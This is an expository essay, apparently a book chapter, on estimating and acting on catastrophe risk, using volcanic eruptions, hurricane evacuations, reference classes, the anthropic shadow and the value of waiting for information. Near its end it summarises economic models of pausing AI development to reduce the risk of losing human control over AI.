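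Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann (2013), in *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century*, used reports on 228 volcanoes from 2000 to mid-2011. About half of the steep-sided stratovolcanoes and large calderas with unrest went on to erupt, as did seven of the nine broad, gently sloping shield volcanoes with a known duration of unrest. Overall, 46 per cent (61 of 134) of the volcanoes with a known duration of unrest erupted, compared with 68 per cent (135 of 198) of those with a known time since the last eruption. Phillipson and colleagues add that observers may be less likely to report unrest when no eruption follows, which would make both percentages too high.

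A third count avoids some of this bias because satellites pass over quiet and restless volcanoes alike. *Global link between deformation and volcanic eruption quantified by satellite imagery* (Biggs, Ebmeier and colleagues, 2014) covers 198 volcanoes over 18 years. The ground rose, sank or shifted at 54 of them, and 25 of those erupted, compared with 9 of the other 144. In some cases, however, the ground moved only during or after the eruption. Counting only movement that came before an eruption reduces the share that erupted from 46 to 31 per cent.

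| Cases counted | Share with an eruption |
|---|---|
| Unrest of known duration (Phillipson and colleagues) | 46% |
| Unrest after a quiet period of known length (Phillipson and colleagues) | 68% |
| Alerts issued before any eruption (Winson and colleagues) | about 42% |
| Ground movement at any time in 18 years (Biggs and colleagues) | 46% |
| Ground movement before an eruption (Biggs and colleagues) | 31% |
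| Ground movement in 3 years, andesitic volcanoes (Biggs and colleagues) | 34% |
| Ground movement in 3 years, rift volcanoes (Biggs and colleagues) | 13% |

Andesite is the magma common at explosive volcanoes such as Pelée, and a rift is where the Earth's crust is pulling apart. An official near a rift volcano who used the 46 per cent would be relying on a figure for the wrong kind of volcano and the wrong length of time.

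The length of the waiting period can also decide whether a case counts as an eruption. Rabaul in Papua New Guinea was restless from 1983 to 1985, which cost the country more than 22 million dollars, and erupted about ten years later. It counts as a false alarm if the waiting period is 30 days but as a success if it is 15 years.

The base rate also depends on what counts as one case. *Predictability of Volcano Eruption* tested alarms based only on the daily number of earthquakes at Piton de la Fournaise, a volcano on Réunion that erupts often. The alarms were in effect 20 per cent of the time and caught 65 per cent of the eruptions, but more than 90 per cent of the alarms were false. A crisis that lasts for months can produce many such alarms and at most one eruption, so the share of alarms that come true is much lower than the share of crises that end in an eruption.

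None of the percentages in the table are base rates in the strict sense, because they all come from volcanoes that had already shown a warning sign. An official who starts from 46 per cent and then applies Bayes' rule to the same unrest counts that unrest twice.

### The outside view

Many people would rather study the volcano in front of them than check how often similar volcanoes have erupted. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that this kind of preference leads to bad forecasts. Forecasters who take what they called an inside view work from the details of the case and a picture of how it will unfold. Those who take an outside view ignore these details and use the statistics of similar cases.

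Their best-known example is a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. Each member estimated how long it would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. Yet his own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

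Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, accepts this kind of evidence but thinks people apply the lesson too widely. He describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked about earlier essays, the students said they had finished those one day before the deadline too. They would have predicted more accurately by repeating that answer without further thought. Yudkowsky compares such predictions to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls, because the new essay is as much like the old ones as they are like each other.

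Yudkowsky's own dispute was about artificial intelligence that could improve itself. One opponent classed this idea with beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had never come true. The economist Robin Hanson instead extrapolated from a handful of past accelerations in growth, including the beginnings of farming and industry, to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky replied that he could just as well choose the origin of life and the appearance of human designers, and conclude that nobody should expect things to go on roughly as before. He calls this exchange "reference class tennis". Apart from the beliefs in a new world, which have little in common with one another, each of these classes has at most a few members that resemble self-improving AI. Experiments on homework can't show that any of the classes is a better guide than reasoning about causes.

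Hanson objected that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had not tried to end the discussion. He thought the two views differ in degree, with an outside view using simple, widely tested categories and an inside view using more theoretical ones with longer chains of inference. He therefore wanted to know how well Yudkowsky's categories had worked for other people. The question is reasonable because a theory can fit one case perfectly without having made any successful predictions. But Hanson's categories needed the same test, and four accelerations in the history of life provide little evidence that they work.

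The phrase "outside view" can also make a guess sound like statistics. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists what people had called by that name in discussions of AI forecasting. The list includes counting comparable cases, but also extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One forecasting model appears on both his outside-view and inside-view lists. He guesses that only about 20 per cent of uses involve a reference class, and that the rest benefit from the good reputation of reference classes. He recommends giving up both terms and naming the method instead.

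One reviewer of the essay thought this advice went too far, since people also misuse the word "truth" and nobody should give that up. Another still found it useful to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo stood by his advice but called one reviewer's milder version, to ask people what they mean, very sensible. For a mayor who hears that an eruption is unlikely "on the outside view", asking is enough, because the answer will show whether the speaker has a list of comparable volcanoes.

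### Predictions of doom that failed

The argument that people have always predicted doom and have always been wrong is an outside view that puts the frequency of correct predictions at zero, and its strength depends on which predictions are counted. The American preacher William Miller calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by March 1844, and when that failed his followers settled on 22 October. The two dates count as little more than one failure because they came from the same method, and that failure is a reason to distrust calculations from the Book of Daniel. *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Its failure is a reason to be careful with forecasts based on population figures.

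The class also leaves out the warnings that came true, since people seldom remember those as predictions of doom. In 2002 the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* described how a hurricane could flood the city, and Hurricane Katrina did so three years later. Other warnings look like failures because people acted on them. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to produce less of these gases, and the worst of the damage never happened.

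The person making the argument usually chooses the reference class, often after deciding what to conclude. A fair test would set the rule for membership before anyone looks up the outcomes. One such rule is to include warnings of mass death that were based on measurements of the danger itself, such as those for Armero and New Orleans. Predictions of human extinction need separate treatment, because if one had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

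Even someone who accepts the class can't get a probability of zero from it. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, proposed a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. If something has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it will happen next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if every possible frequency from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the first trial. After fifty failed predictions, the probability that the next one will come true is 1/52, or about 2 per cent.

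Suppose that people have predicted the destruction of the town below the volcano fifty times, and have always been wrong. Now there is an earthquake swarm, gas is escaping and the ground is swelling. Geologists find eight other volcanoes that showed the same combination of signs, two of which erupted within a month. Laplace's rule gives 3/10, or 30 per cent. The mayor is impressed by the fifty failures and gives that class a weight of 0.7, leaving 0.3 for the eight volcanoes. Her estimate is

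0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.30 ≈ 0.10.

Of these 10 percentage points, 9 come from the eight volcanoes, the class the mayor trusts less. With 500 failed predictions instead of 50, the estimate would only fall from about 10 per cent to 9. More failed predictions can only reduce their own small share, so the estimate depends mainly on how much weight she gives the volcanoes. A weight of 0.1 gives about 5 per cent and a weight of 0.5 gives 16. She can't get this weight from the records, but she may not need to know it precisely. Her action threshold is 0.5 per cent, so even with 500 failed predictions, she should evacuate unless she is about 99 per cent sure that the eight volcanoes are irrelevant.

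Laplace's rule has a weakness of its own, which is that it gives a probability of one half before any trials. That is absurdly high for the destruction of a town, and with only eight cases the starting point still matters. Statisticians often start from the broad class instead. If b is the rate in the broad class and m is the number of cases it is worth, the estimate becomes

(s + m × b) / (n + m).

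With b at 2 per cent and m at 10, the estimate from the eight volcanoes is about 12 per cent. If there were eighty similar volcanoes and twenty had erupted, it would be 22 per cent. This is a gradual version of Reichenbach's advice, in which the narrow class counts for more as it grows. Choosing m still requires judging how relevant fifty failed prophecies are to a swelling volcano, and a geologist might well say they are not relevant at all.

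### What a safe record proves

A chemical plant that has run for 30 years without an explosion seems safe. If the true chance of an explosion were 10 per cent a year, however, the probability of 30 years without one would be 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. That is unlikely but not extraordinary. Statisticians usually set the limit at 5 per cent and ask which annual risk p would give a clean record that often:

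(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small risks p is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. When n is 30, the rule gives an upper limit of about 10 per cent a year, at 95 per cent confidence. Laplace's rule gives a single estimate for the same plant of 1/32, or about 3 per cent. The true risk may be far below both figures.

The same calculation applies to nuclear war. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, and no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since. That record alone is consistent with a risk of up to about 4 per cent a year. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 a year would take 3,000 years without such a war. People who believe the risk is much lower may be right, but they need other evidence, such as how the warning systems work and how leaders have behaved in past crises.

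Pooling many similar cases gives a longer record. A hundred plants that each run for 30 years provide 3,000 years of experience, and if none has exploded, the upper limit falls to 0.1 per cent a year. Biggs and colleagues pool many volcanoes to make up for a short period of observation. But the limit applies to the average of the pool, and one badly maintained plant may exceed it, just as an average for all volcanoes hides the difference between rift and andesitic volcanoes.

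A long record is also useless if the process behind it changes. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and finally wrings its neck. If the chicken uses Laplace's rule, its estimate of the danger falls each morning and is lowest on the morning it dies. The fates of other chickens on the farm would have been more useful to it than more days of feeding, because they show that the owner feeds chickens in order to slaughter them.

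The same mistake is possible with a dam whose concrete is slowly decaying, since its first 30 years are weak evidence about its fortieth. Change can also make old cases too alarming. Airliners crash much less often per flight than they did in the 1970s, so a passenger who counts every crash since then overestimates the risk. People need to understand what produced a record before they use it. Phillipson and colleagues found that the length of a volcano's quiet period correlates only poorly with the length of the unrest that follows, and concluded that a volcano can erupt after centuries of quiet without a long period of unrest. People who assume that a long quiet must end in long unrest may therefore have less time to act than they expect.

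### Catastrophes that leave nobody to count them

Humanity can't learn from its own extinction the way the town can learn from other towns that volcanoes have destroyed. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record therefore makes some catastrophes look rarer than they are. Their examples are asteroid and comet impacts, the largest volcanic eruptions, and exploding stars near the Earth.

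Imagine 1,000 planets like ours. In any century a great impact strikes 10 per cent of them, and nine out of ten such impacts kill everyone. After a century, 900 planets have had no impact, 90 are dead, and 10 have survived one. On the 910 planets where anyone is left to write history, only 10 histories contain an impact, or 1.1 per cent. The survivors would underestimate the risk about ninefold. In general, if P is the probability of the catastrophe and Q is the probability that observers survive it, the share of surviving histories that contain one is

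P × Q / (1 − P + P × Q).

As Q approaches zero, so does this share, however large P is. The missing part of the record is the anthropic shadow.

Critics accept this arithmetic but deny that it makes ordinary estimates too low. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against treating the shadow like the bias that comes from studying only survivors. To illustrate the disagreement, suppose the rate of impacts is either 10 per cent or 1 per cent a century, and our records show none for 30 centuries. The probability of such a record is 0.04 at the higher rate and 0.74 at the lower one, so on the ordinary calculation it favours the lower rate by about 17 to 1.

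Someone worried about the shadow would count only planets with survivors, because we could not have found ourselves on any other kind. Among those planets, a clean record has a probability of 0.72 at the higher rate and 0.97 at the lower one. The evidence for the lower rate is then very weak, at 1.35 to 1.

The critics answer that this calculation leaves out our existence, which was less likely if impacts were common. Including it restores the 17 to 1 figure. A story by the philosopher John Leslie makes their answer plausible. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. He could never have observed his own death, but he would be foolish to conclude that his survival is no evidence about whether they meant to hit him.

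Defenders of the shadow can reply that the prisoner was alive before the shots and could have expected to die, whereas none of us was waiting to see whether an asteroid would prevent human evolution. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own existence counts as evidence here. The reply is much weaker for dangers that people have lived through. Anyone who remembers the Cold War was in the prisoner's position, so the years without a nuclear war are evidence about the risk, within the limits of the rule of three. Failed predictions of extinction within living memory are evidence too. On the critics' view, they count against the next such prediction, but no more than fifty failures would count against any other kind of prediction, and they are weak evidence against a prediction that rests on different grounds.

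For some of these dangers, researchers can avoid the dispute by using records that would exist whether or not anyone survived on Earth. The Moon has passed through the same stream of asteroids and has kept its craters. Astronomers can use those craters to estimate how often large objects hit the Earth, after allowing for the Moon's smaller size and weaker gravity.

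## What is gained by carrying on until more is known?

Waiting to learn more can be better than acting at once, even when the probability of a catastrophe has passed the action threshold. After the earthquake swarm, when the probability of an eruption is about 2 per cent, the town below the volcano should leave if its only other option is to stay all month. But it could also stay one more day, test the volcano's gas, and then decide.

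### One more day for a test

Suppose the gas test is positive in 90 per cent of the cases where an eruption is coming and in 10 per cent of the others. Imagine 1,000 towns in this position. Twenty of their volcanoes will erupt within the month, and the test is positive for 18 of those. It is also positive for 98 of the 980 volcanoes that will stay quiet. If every town leaves after a positive result and stays after a negative one, 116 towns pay for an evacuation and an eruption catches two. The average cost is

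(116 × 60 million + 2 × 12 billion) / 1,000 ≈ 31 million dollars.

Leaving at once costs 60 million, so the test saves 29 million on average. This saving is the value of information.

The volcano may erupt while the town is waiting for the result. If an eruption is equally likely on each of the thirty days, the chance of one on the day of the test is about 0.067 per cent, which adds about 8 million dollars to the expected cost. This is a slight overestimate, because it double-counts the few eruptions that the test would have missed. The total is about 39 million, still well below 60 million, so the town should wait a day. The cost-loss rule compares only leaving with staying for the whole month and learning nothing more.

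Waiting stops being worthwhile if too much of the danger falls on the day of the test. The town should leave without testing if the chance of an eruption that day is above 0.24 per cent, which is the 29 million the test saves divided by the 12 billion at stake. That threshold is less than four times an even daily share of the month's risk, so a swarm that is quickly getting stronger could be enough to rule out waiting.

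A perfect test would reduce the expected cost from 60 million to 2 per cent of that, or 1.2 million, saving 58.8 million. Waiting a day for it would still cost more than it saved if the day's risk exceeded 0.49 per cent, almost exactly the action threshold. The two figures are so close because information can never save more than the cost C of the emergency action, while waiting costs the day's risk times L. An official can therefore rule out waiting whenever the risk during the wait alone is above the threshold, even with no idea how good the next observation will be.

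### When waiting is worth nothing

An observation is useful only if at least one possible result would change what people do. A negative gas test divides the odds of an eruption by nine. If the probability was 2 per cent before the test, a negative result lowers it to 0.23 per cent, which is below the threshold for leaving, so the residents can stay. If it was 5 per cent, a negative result lowers it to 0.58 per cent, which is still above the threshold, so they would have to leave whatever the test showed. If the probability is very low to begin with, even a positive result does not justify leaving.

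| Probability of eruption | Cheapest choice without the test | Expected cost with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | stay, 6 million | 6 million | 0 |
| 0.1% | stay, 12 million | 7.2 million | 4.8 million |
| 0.5% | either, 60 million | 12.2 million | 47.8 million |
| 2% | leave, 60 million | 31 million | 29 million |
| 4% | leave, 60 million | 55.9 million | 4.1 million |
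| 5% | leave, 60 million | 60 million | 0 |

The costs in the table do not include the risk during the day of the test. At 4 per cent, that risk is an expected loss of about 16 million dollars, four times the value of the test, so the town should leave at once. The test is most valuable at the threshold, where leaving and staying cost the same and any result would decide between them. When officials ask for more research before they decide, it is reasonable to ask which finding would change their decision. If they cannot name one, the research is not a reason to wait, though it may still be useful for something else.

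Information is also useless for a decision if it arrives too late. On Guadeloupe, the American laboratory's finding about the July ash could still help people decide when to go home, but the prefect would have had to delay the evacuation order by five weeks to take it into account.

A result must also arrive early enough to act on. If evacuating the town takes two days, starting now exposes the residents to danger on the first two days, and waiting a day for the test exposes them on the third as well. The risk added by waiting is therefore the third day's, which may be much higher than today's if the volcano's unrest is increasing.

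The same calculation applies each time the town considers waiting another day. A second gas test is worth less than the first if the same underground hot water could cause a false positive in both. Having already lost two days to inconclusive tests is not a reason to wait a third.

### Steps that nobody can undo

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a slower version of this decision in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They asked when to develop wilderness if the development is irreversible and people will later learn more about what the land is worth to them. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. The OECD defines the "quasi-option value" they identified as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

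Suppose a government is considering damming a valley. The dam would bring in 10 million dollars in its first ten years. After that, it would either bring in another 50 million if people turn out to care little about the valley, or lose 40 million if they turn out to care a lot. Both are equally likely, and in ten years the government will know which is true. Building now has an expected value of 10 + 5 = 15 million, which looks better than never building. But if the government waits ten years and builds only if people care little, it has an even chance of gaining 50 million, which is worth 25 million. Waiting ten years and then building without having learned anything would be worth only 5 million. The difference of 20 million is the quasi-option value, and it outweighs the 10 million the government gives up by waiting.

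This argument favours postponing whichever step is irreversible, and that step is sometimes the precaution. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) argues for delay in business. A firm usually can't get its money back from a factory, but it can often postpone building and learn more about prices and costs first. The same reasoning can favour postponing an expensive sea wall. For Arrow and Fisher, however, development was the irreversible step, so they concluded that an efficient policy would usually restrict it. In the debate over cutting greenhouse gas emissions early, both sides can appeal to irreversibility, because the gas stays in the air and the money spent on a wind farm can't be recovered. They therefore have to compare how much each loss would matter and how soon they will learn more.

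Leaving preserves more options than staying, provided that a short evacuation is cheap, because evacuees can come home but deaths can't be reversed. If the residents could spend the day of the gas test elsewhere for less than about 400 dollars each, they should leave before the test, since they would avoid that day's risk and still learn the result. The 60 million dollars is a reason to wait in place only if the town has to spend most of it as soon as people leave.

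The claim that irreversible harm and future learning justify more caution today has exceptions. It is most secure for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build the dam. When people can choose how far to go, the prospect of learning can justify going further now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the claim holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. The claim holds if information is more valuable when people keep more flexibility. This is true of the valley, because the government can use what it learns only if it has not built the dam.

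### Waiting for a better hurricane forecast

Hurricane forecasts improve as a storm approaches, so officials get better information by waiting. But they typically have to decide whether to evacuate a coast 48 to 72 hours before the storm arrives, when its path is still very uncertain.

In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (2008), Eva Regnier used a model of storm movement based on past Atlantic hurricanes to estimate how often officials would order unnecessary evacuations if they accepted no more than a 10 per cent chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes. With typical evacuation times, at least 76 per cent of their evacuations would be false alarms, and in some places more than 90 per cent. For every 100 hurricanes that strike, these officials would order 90 necessary evacuations and at least 285 unnecessary ones, or 810 unnecessary ones where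 the share of false alarms is 90 per cent.

These false alarms come from having to decide early, so a faster evacuation would prevent some of them. Regnier estimated that reducing the lead time for large population centres from 72 to 48 hours could save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, though the savings vary greatly between places. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) used actual US National Hurricane Center forecasts from 2014 to 2018 and found that, in some regions, each six-hour cut in lead time between 72 and 48 hours can reduce the false-alarm rate by more than 10 per cent. Spending on roads and buses can therefore reduce false alarms, as spending on better forecasting can.

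The value of waiting can differ between two cities with the same forecast. In *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, Regnier and Harr imagine a strong hurricane 36 hours away from a city, with a 30 per cent chance of bringing hurricane-force winds there. In Miami, it could be right to order the evacuation now, because the forecast will not improve much for at least 12 hours. In Norfolk, Virginia, the next 6 to 12 hours will probably show whether the storm is turning away, so the city could be right to wait and order a faster evacuation if the storm does not turn.

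Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an evacuation costs 1 unit and a strike on a full city costs 10. In Norfolk, the 30 per cent will become either 0 or 60 per cent within 12 hours, with equal chances. Let x be the share of the loss that a late evacuation fails to prevent but an early one would have prevented. Waiting then has an expected cost of

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.6 × 10 × x) = 0.5 + 3x.

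Evacuating now costs 1, so waiting is better if x is less than one sixth. In Miami, the probability will still be 30 per cent in 12 hours, so waiting costs 1 + 3x, which is never less than the cost of evacuating now. A complete solution would start from the last moment when an evacuation could still work, find the best choice for every possible forecast, and then work backwards one forecast at a time. Regnier and Harr consider this unrealistic during most storms because the costs and future forecasts are too hard to quantify. They suggest giving officials a simpler estimate of how much the forecast is likely to improve in the next few updates.

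They calculated such estimates from 10,000 simulated storms, setting the alarm level so that it caught 90 per cent of the storms that struck. With 24 hours of lead time, 36 per cent of all threatening storms caused a false alarm in Norfolk and 48 per cent in Miami. These are shares of storms, so they cannot be compared with the 76 per cent, which is a share of evacuations. They also found that shortening the lead time hardly helped until it fell below about 40 hours. Regnier's later study of real forecasts found that, in some regions, shortening it from 72 to 48 hours also helped. The later result is probably the better guide for those regions, because the simulated forecasts relied only on past storm tracks and had very little skill.

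### When the catastrophe may already be under way

A quiet day on the volcano is good news because one of the dangerous days has passed. Quiet is much weaker evidence of safety if a catastrophe appears long after it is triggered. The Greenland ice sheet, for example, may already have passed a temperature beyond which it will melt irreversibly, and nobody would see the full effect for a long time.

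Liski and Salanié model such cases in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2026). A planner controls a stock, such as the number of infected people or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. If the stock exceeds an unknown level, it triggers a catastrophe, which arrives after a delay of unknown length. The planner sees the catastrophe only when it arrives. Liski and Salanié define the legacy of the past as the probability that earlier increases in the stock have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet arrived.

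Suppose the stock has just risen in a single step that had a 20 per cent chance of triggering the catastrophe, and the delay would then be D years on average. Liski and Salanié assume that a triggered catastrophe is equally likely to arrive in any year, however long it has been pending. After t quiet years, the legacy is

0.2 × e^(−t/D) / (0.8 + 0.2 × e^(−t/D)).

Ten quiet years reduce the legacy from 20 per cent to about 0.001 per cent if the average delay is one year, to 8 per cent if it is ten years, and only to 17 per cent if it is fifty years. The legacy therefore depends on how the stock reached its present level as well as on the level itself. It is higher if emissions rose quickly in recent years than if they reached the same level long ago and nothing has happened since.

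Liski and Salanié show that a higher legacy can call for less caution as well as more. They compare two target levels for the stock. Q_D is the level the planner would aim for if a catastrophe were certainly on its way. Q_E is the level at which the planner would stop raising the stock if nothing had been triggered so far. Both are below the level that would be best if catastrophes were impossible.

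Raising the stock a little further can do harm in two ways. If the catastrophe is not yet under way, it may trigger one. If it is already under way, a higher stock may make the damage worse. Let π be the legacy, h the chance that the next unit of stock triggers a catastrophe that is not yet under way, D(Q) the damage that a catastrophe would do at stock level Q, and D′(Q) the extra damage from having one more unit of stock when it arrives. If the planner stops raising the stock at Q, the gain from one more unit must equal

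k × [(1 − π) × h × D(Q) + π × D′(Q)],

where k is a number below 1 that allows for the delay. As the legacy rises, the first term counts for less and the second for more. If D′(Q) is the smaller of the two harms, more legacy makes a further increase less costly, and the planner goes further. If D′(Q) is the larger, the planner holds back.

Liski and Salanié use the example of a skater on thin ice that may already have cracked. If the damage from falling through depends on the distance to the shore, a skater who suspects a crack should turn back. But if falling through would be just as bad anywhere on the lake, turning back achieves nothing, and the skater may as well go on enjoying the skating.

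Liski and Salanié also apply the model to an epidemic that could overwhelm the hospitals. In one simulation the planner cares a great deal about economic activity, and the targets Q_E and Q_D are 50 and 110 infections, in arbitrary units. Infections start at 32 and rise to a level between the two targets, and a higher legacy makes that level higher. Liski and Salanié call this behaviour fatalistic and say that it conflicts with prudence. In another simulation the planner cares more about preventing deaths, and Q_D is below Q_E. Infections start at 230, and any legacy above zero makes a complete lockdown the best first step. As time passes without a catastrophe, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming and lets infections rise back to 230. A higher legacy makes the lockdown longer but does not change the final level of infections.

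The fatalistic result depends on the model's assumptions that the planner can reduce the damage only by lowering the stock, and that nothing can delay or stop a catastrophe once it is triggered. A real government could also add hospital beds, which would reduce the damage without stopping economic activity. If restrictions could also delay the collapse of the hospitals, a high legacy would be a stronger reason to impose them.

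The model is still useful for understanding disagreements. Liski and Salanié point out that Sweden adopted much more lenient policies against Covid-19 than Finland and Norway, although the three countries had similar health care and values. In their model, governments with the same values can be right to choose different policies if infections reached their present level at different speeds. A difference in policy is therefore only weak evidence that one of the governments was wrong, though this does not show that any of them reasoned this way.

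### Learning by going on and learning while stopped

The town's gas test gives the same information whether or not residents stay home. But some information about a new technology comes only from using it more. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from expanding a technology, from learning by waiting, which comes with time while the scale of use stays the same. The paper assumes that expansion can't be reversed, which makes learning by doing risky, while learning by waiting delays the technology's benefits.

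Observing more cases cannot always replace observing for longer, as a new drug shows. Giving it to a million people for a month can reveal a rare allergic reaction that a small trial would miss. But if the drug causes cancer only after five years, a month of use will not reveal it, however many people take it. A company that expands quickly because nobody has fallen ill makes the same mistake as a planner who relies on a few years without harm when the harm would take fifty years to appear.

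Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how a government should regulate a firm that knows more about its technology than the government does. They assume that the firm gains disproportionately if the technology is good or bears less than its share of the harm if it is bad. Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology that changes as the government learns more. The firm may stay below the cap as long as it likes, which it might do because it has received bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping at a small scale. A reason strong enough to slow down a firm that gives too little weight to harm would also be strong enough for a government that gives harm its full weight, so the government doesn't need to know what the firm has learned.

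This policy provably gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm learns beyond what the government knows. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the government would have no reason to replace later. But the proof gives no number for the cap. To set it, the government has to work out how fast it would expand the technology itself, given its own beliefs about the benefits and the harm.

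Koh and Sanguanmoo apply their argument to artificial intelligence and discuss a 2023 public letter that called for a pause in large AI experiments. They think the letter now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a lot. This learning is a real benefit of continuing. The absence of significant harm is a weaker reason, because people would also see a few years without it if a danger had a long delay.

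### Models of when to pause

Economists have also tried to calculate what a pause in AI development would be worth. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which could result from developing a stronger system or from running the current one. A pause in development removes only the first risk, but it can also give researchers time to make every later system safer.

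Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). If development resumes after a pause exactly as it would otherwise have gone, the reduction in H from a short pause is, per month,

m × A − w.

Here A is the hazard still ahead, m is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the hazard of running the current system for another month. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds danger. The gas test involves the same comparison between what people learn and the danger while they wait.

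In Gan's main scenario, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 per cent probability of ending in catastrophe, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. At the start, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 of that hazard. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. From about month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the current system is already dangerous and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer.

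Gan describes the scenario's magnitudes as "judgments, not estimates". The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, and Gan notes that other forecasters and surveys of AI researchers give much lower figures, such as 25 per cent or 5 to 10 per cent. Nobody has measured m. Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 per cent to 40 per cent, which is also the figure in that example. The reduction is therefore an assumption of the model and can't be evidence that pauses work.

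The conclusion that a pause at the very start would reduce the risk is less sensitive to these judgements than some others. By the formula, it holds even if a month of research removes only about 0.17 per cent of the later hazard, a fiftieth of what Gan assumes. Changing the 75 per cent hardly affects this result, because A and w rise and fall together. But the result does depend on the early systems being fairly safe. If running them were much more dangerous, research would have to be much more productive for an early pause to be worthwhile.

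People may learn more from research on a stronger system, which is a reason to continue for a while before pausing. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause that moves computing power from development to safety research. If every month of research is equally productive and its results stay useful, it is best to start immediately. If research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, it is best to start after about nine months. The pause then reduces the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45. This is a small gain for nine months of continued development, and it depends on both conditions being true.

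Slowing down without learning can increase the danger. One rule that Gan studies limits the computing power available for development. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points because dangerous systems stay in use for longer. A complete pause at the start still lowers the probability by about 5 percentage points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the developer then moves more quickly through the stages where running a system is dangerous. Pauses that start after month 13 do not have this benefit. The benefit also depends on the assumption that faster progress does not make each step more dangerous, which many people who worry about a sudden jump after a pause would dispute.

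A regulator might also want to promise limits on both the monthly risk and the delay, because a rival could catch up during a long pause. In the scenario, safety research has to reduce the danger of running the final system by a factor of about 57, and no milestone may come more than a year late. Nobody can guarantee both limits if research might be less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. (The two 57s are a coincidence.) If it is at least 69 per cent as productive, one way to guarantee both is to study safety for a year before continuing, and to keep putting all spare computing power into safety research until the period ends. Between 57 and 69 per cent, Gan's results don't show whether both limits can be guaranteed.

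With better evidence about how productive safety research is, a regulator could keep these promises while giving up less of the value of AI services. A regulator who can rule out only productivities below 69 per cent of Gan's figure has to give up about 13 per cent of that value over five years. One who can rule out everything below the full figure can choose a plan that gives up about 4 per cent. However, if research turns out to be exactly as productive as Gan assumes, the probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent under this second plan, compared with 2 per cent under the more cautious one.

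## Why do people and organisations carry on past warnings?

Continuing the default policy can be a considered choice, as when the town below the volcano stays one more day for a gas test. But people often carry on past a warning without weighing the options. They notice the sign and conclude that it means little, or that it isn't yet strong enough to act on.

### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) tested what people do when they see a sign of danger together. They asked male students at Columbia University to wait in a small room and fill in a questionnaire before an interview. Soon harmless artificial smoke began to puff out of a vent in the wall, and within about four minutes it was thick enough to blur their vision. The experimenters ended the session if nobody reported the smoke within six minutes of a student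 first noticing it.

| Who was in the room | Number of sessions | Sessions in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| Three students | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 1 (10%) |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to act as a student alone, the chance of nobody reporting the smoke would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2 per cent. But nobody reported it in five of the eight groups. The students who did not report it said afterwards that they had not thought it was a fire. Most had thought it was steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two had thought it was a truth gas. Most also said they had paid little attention to the others in the room.

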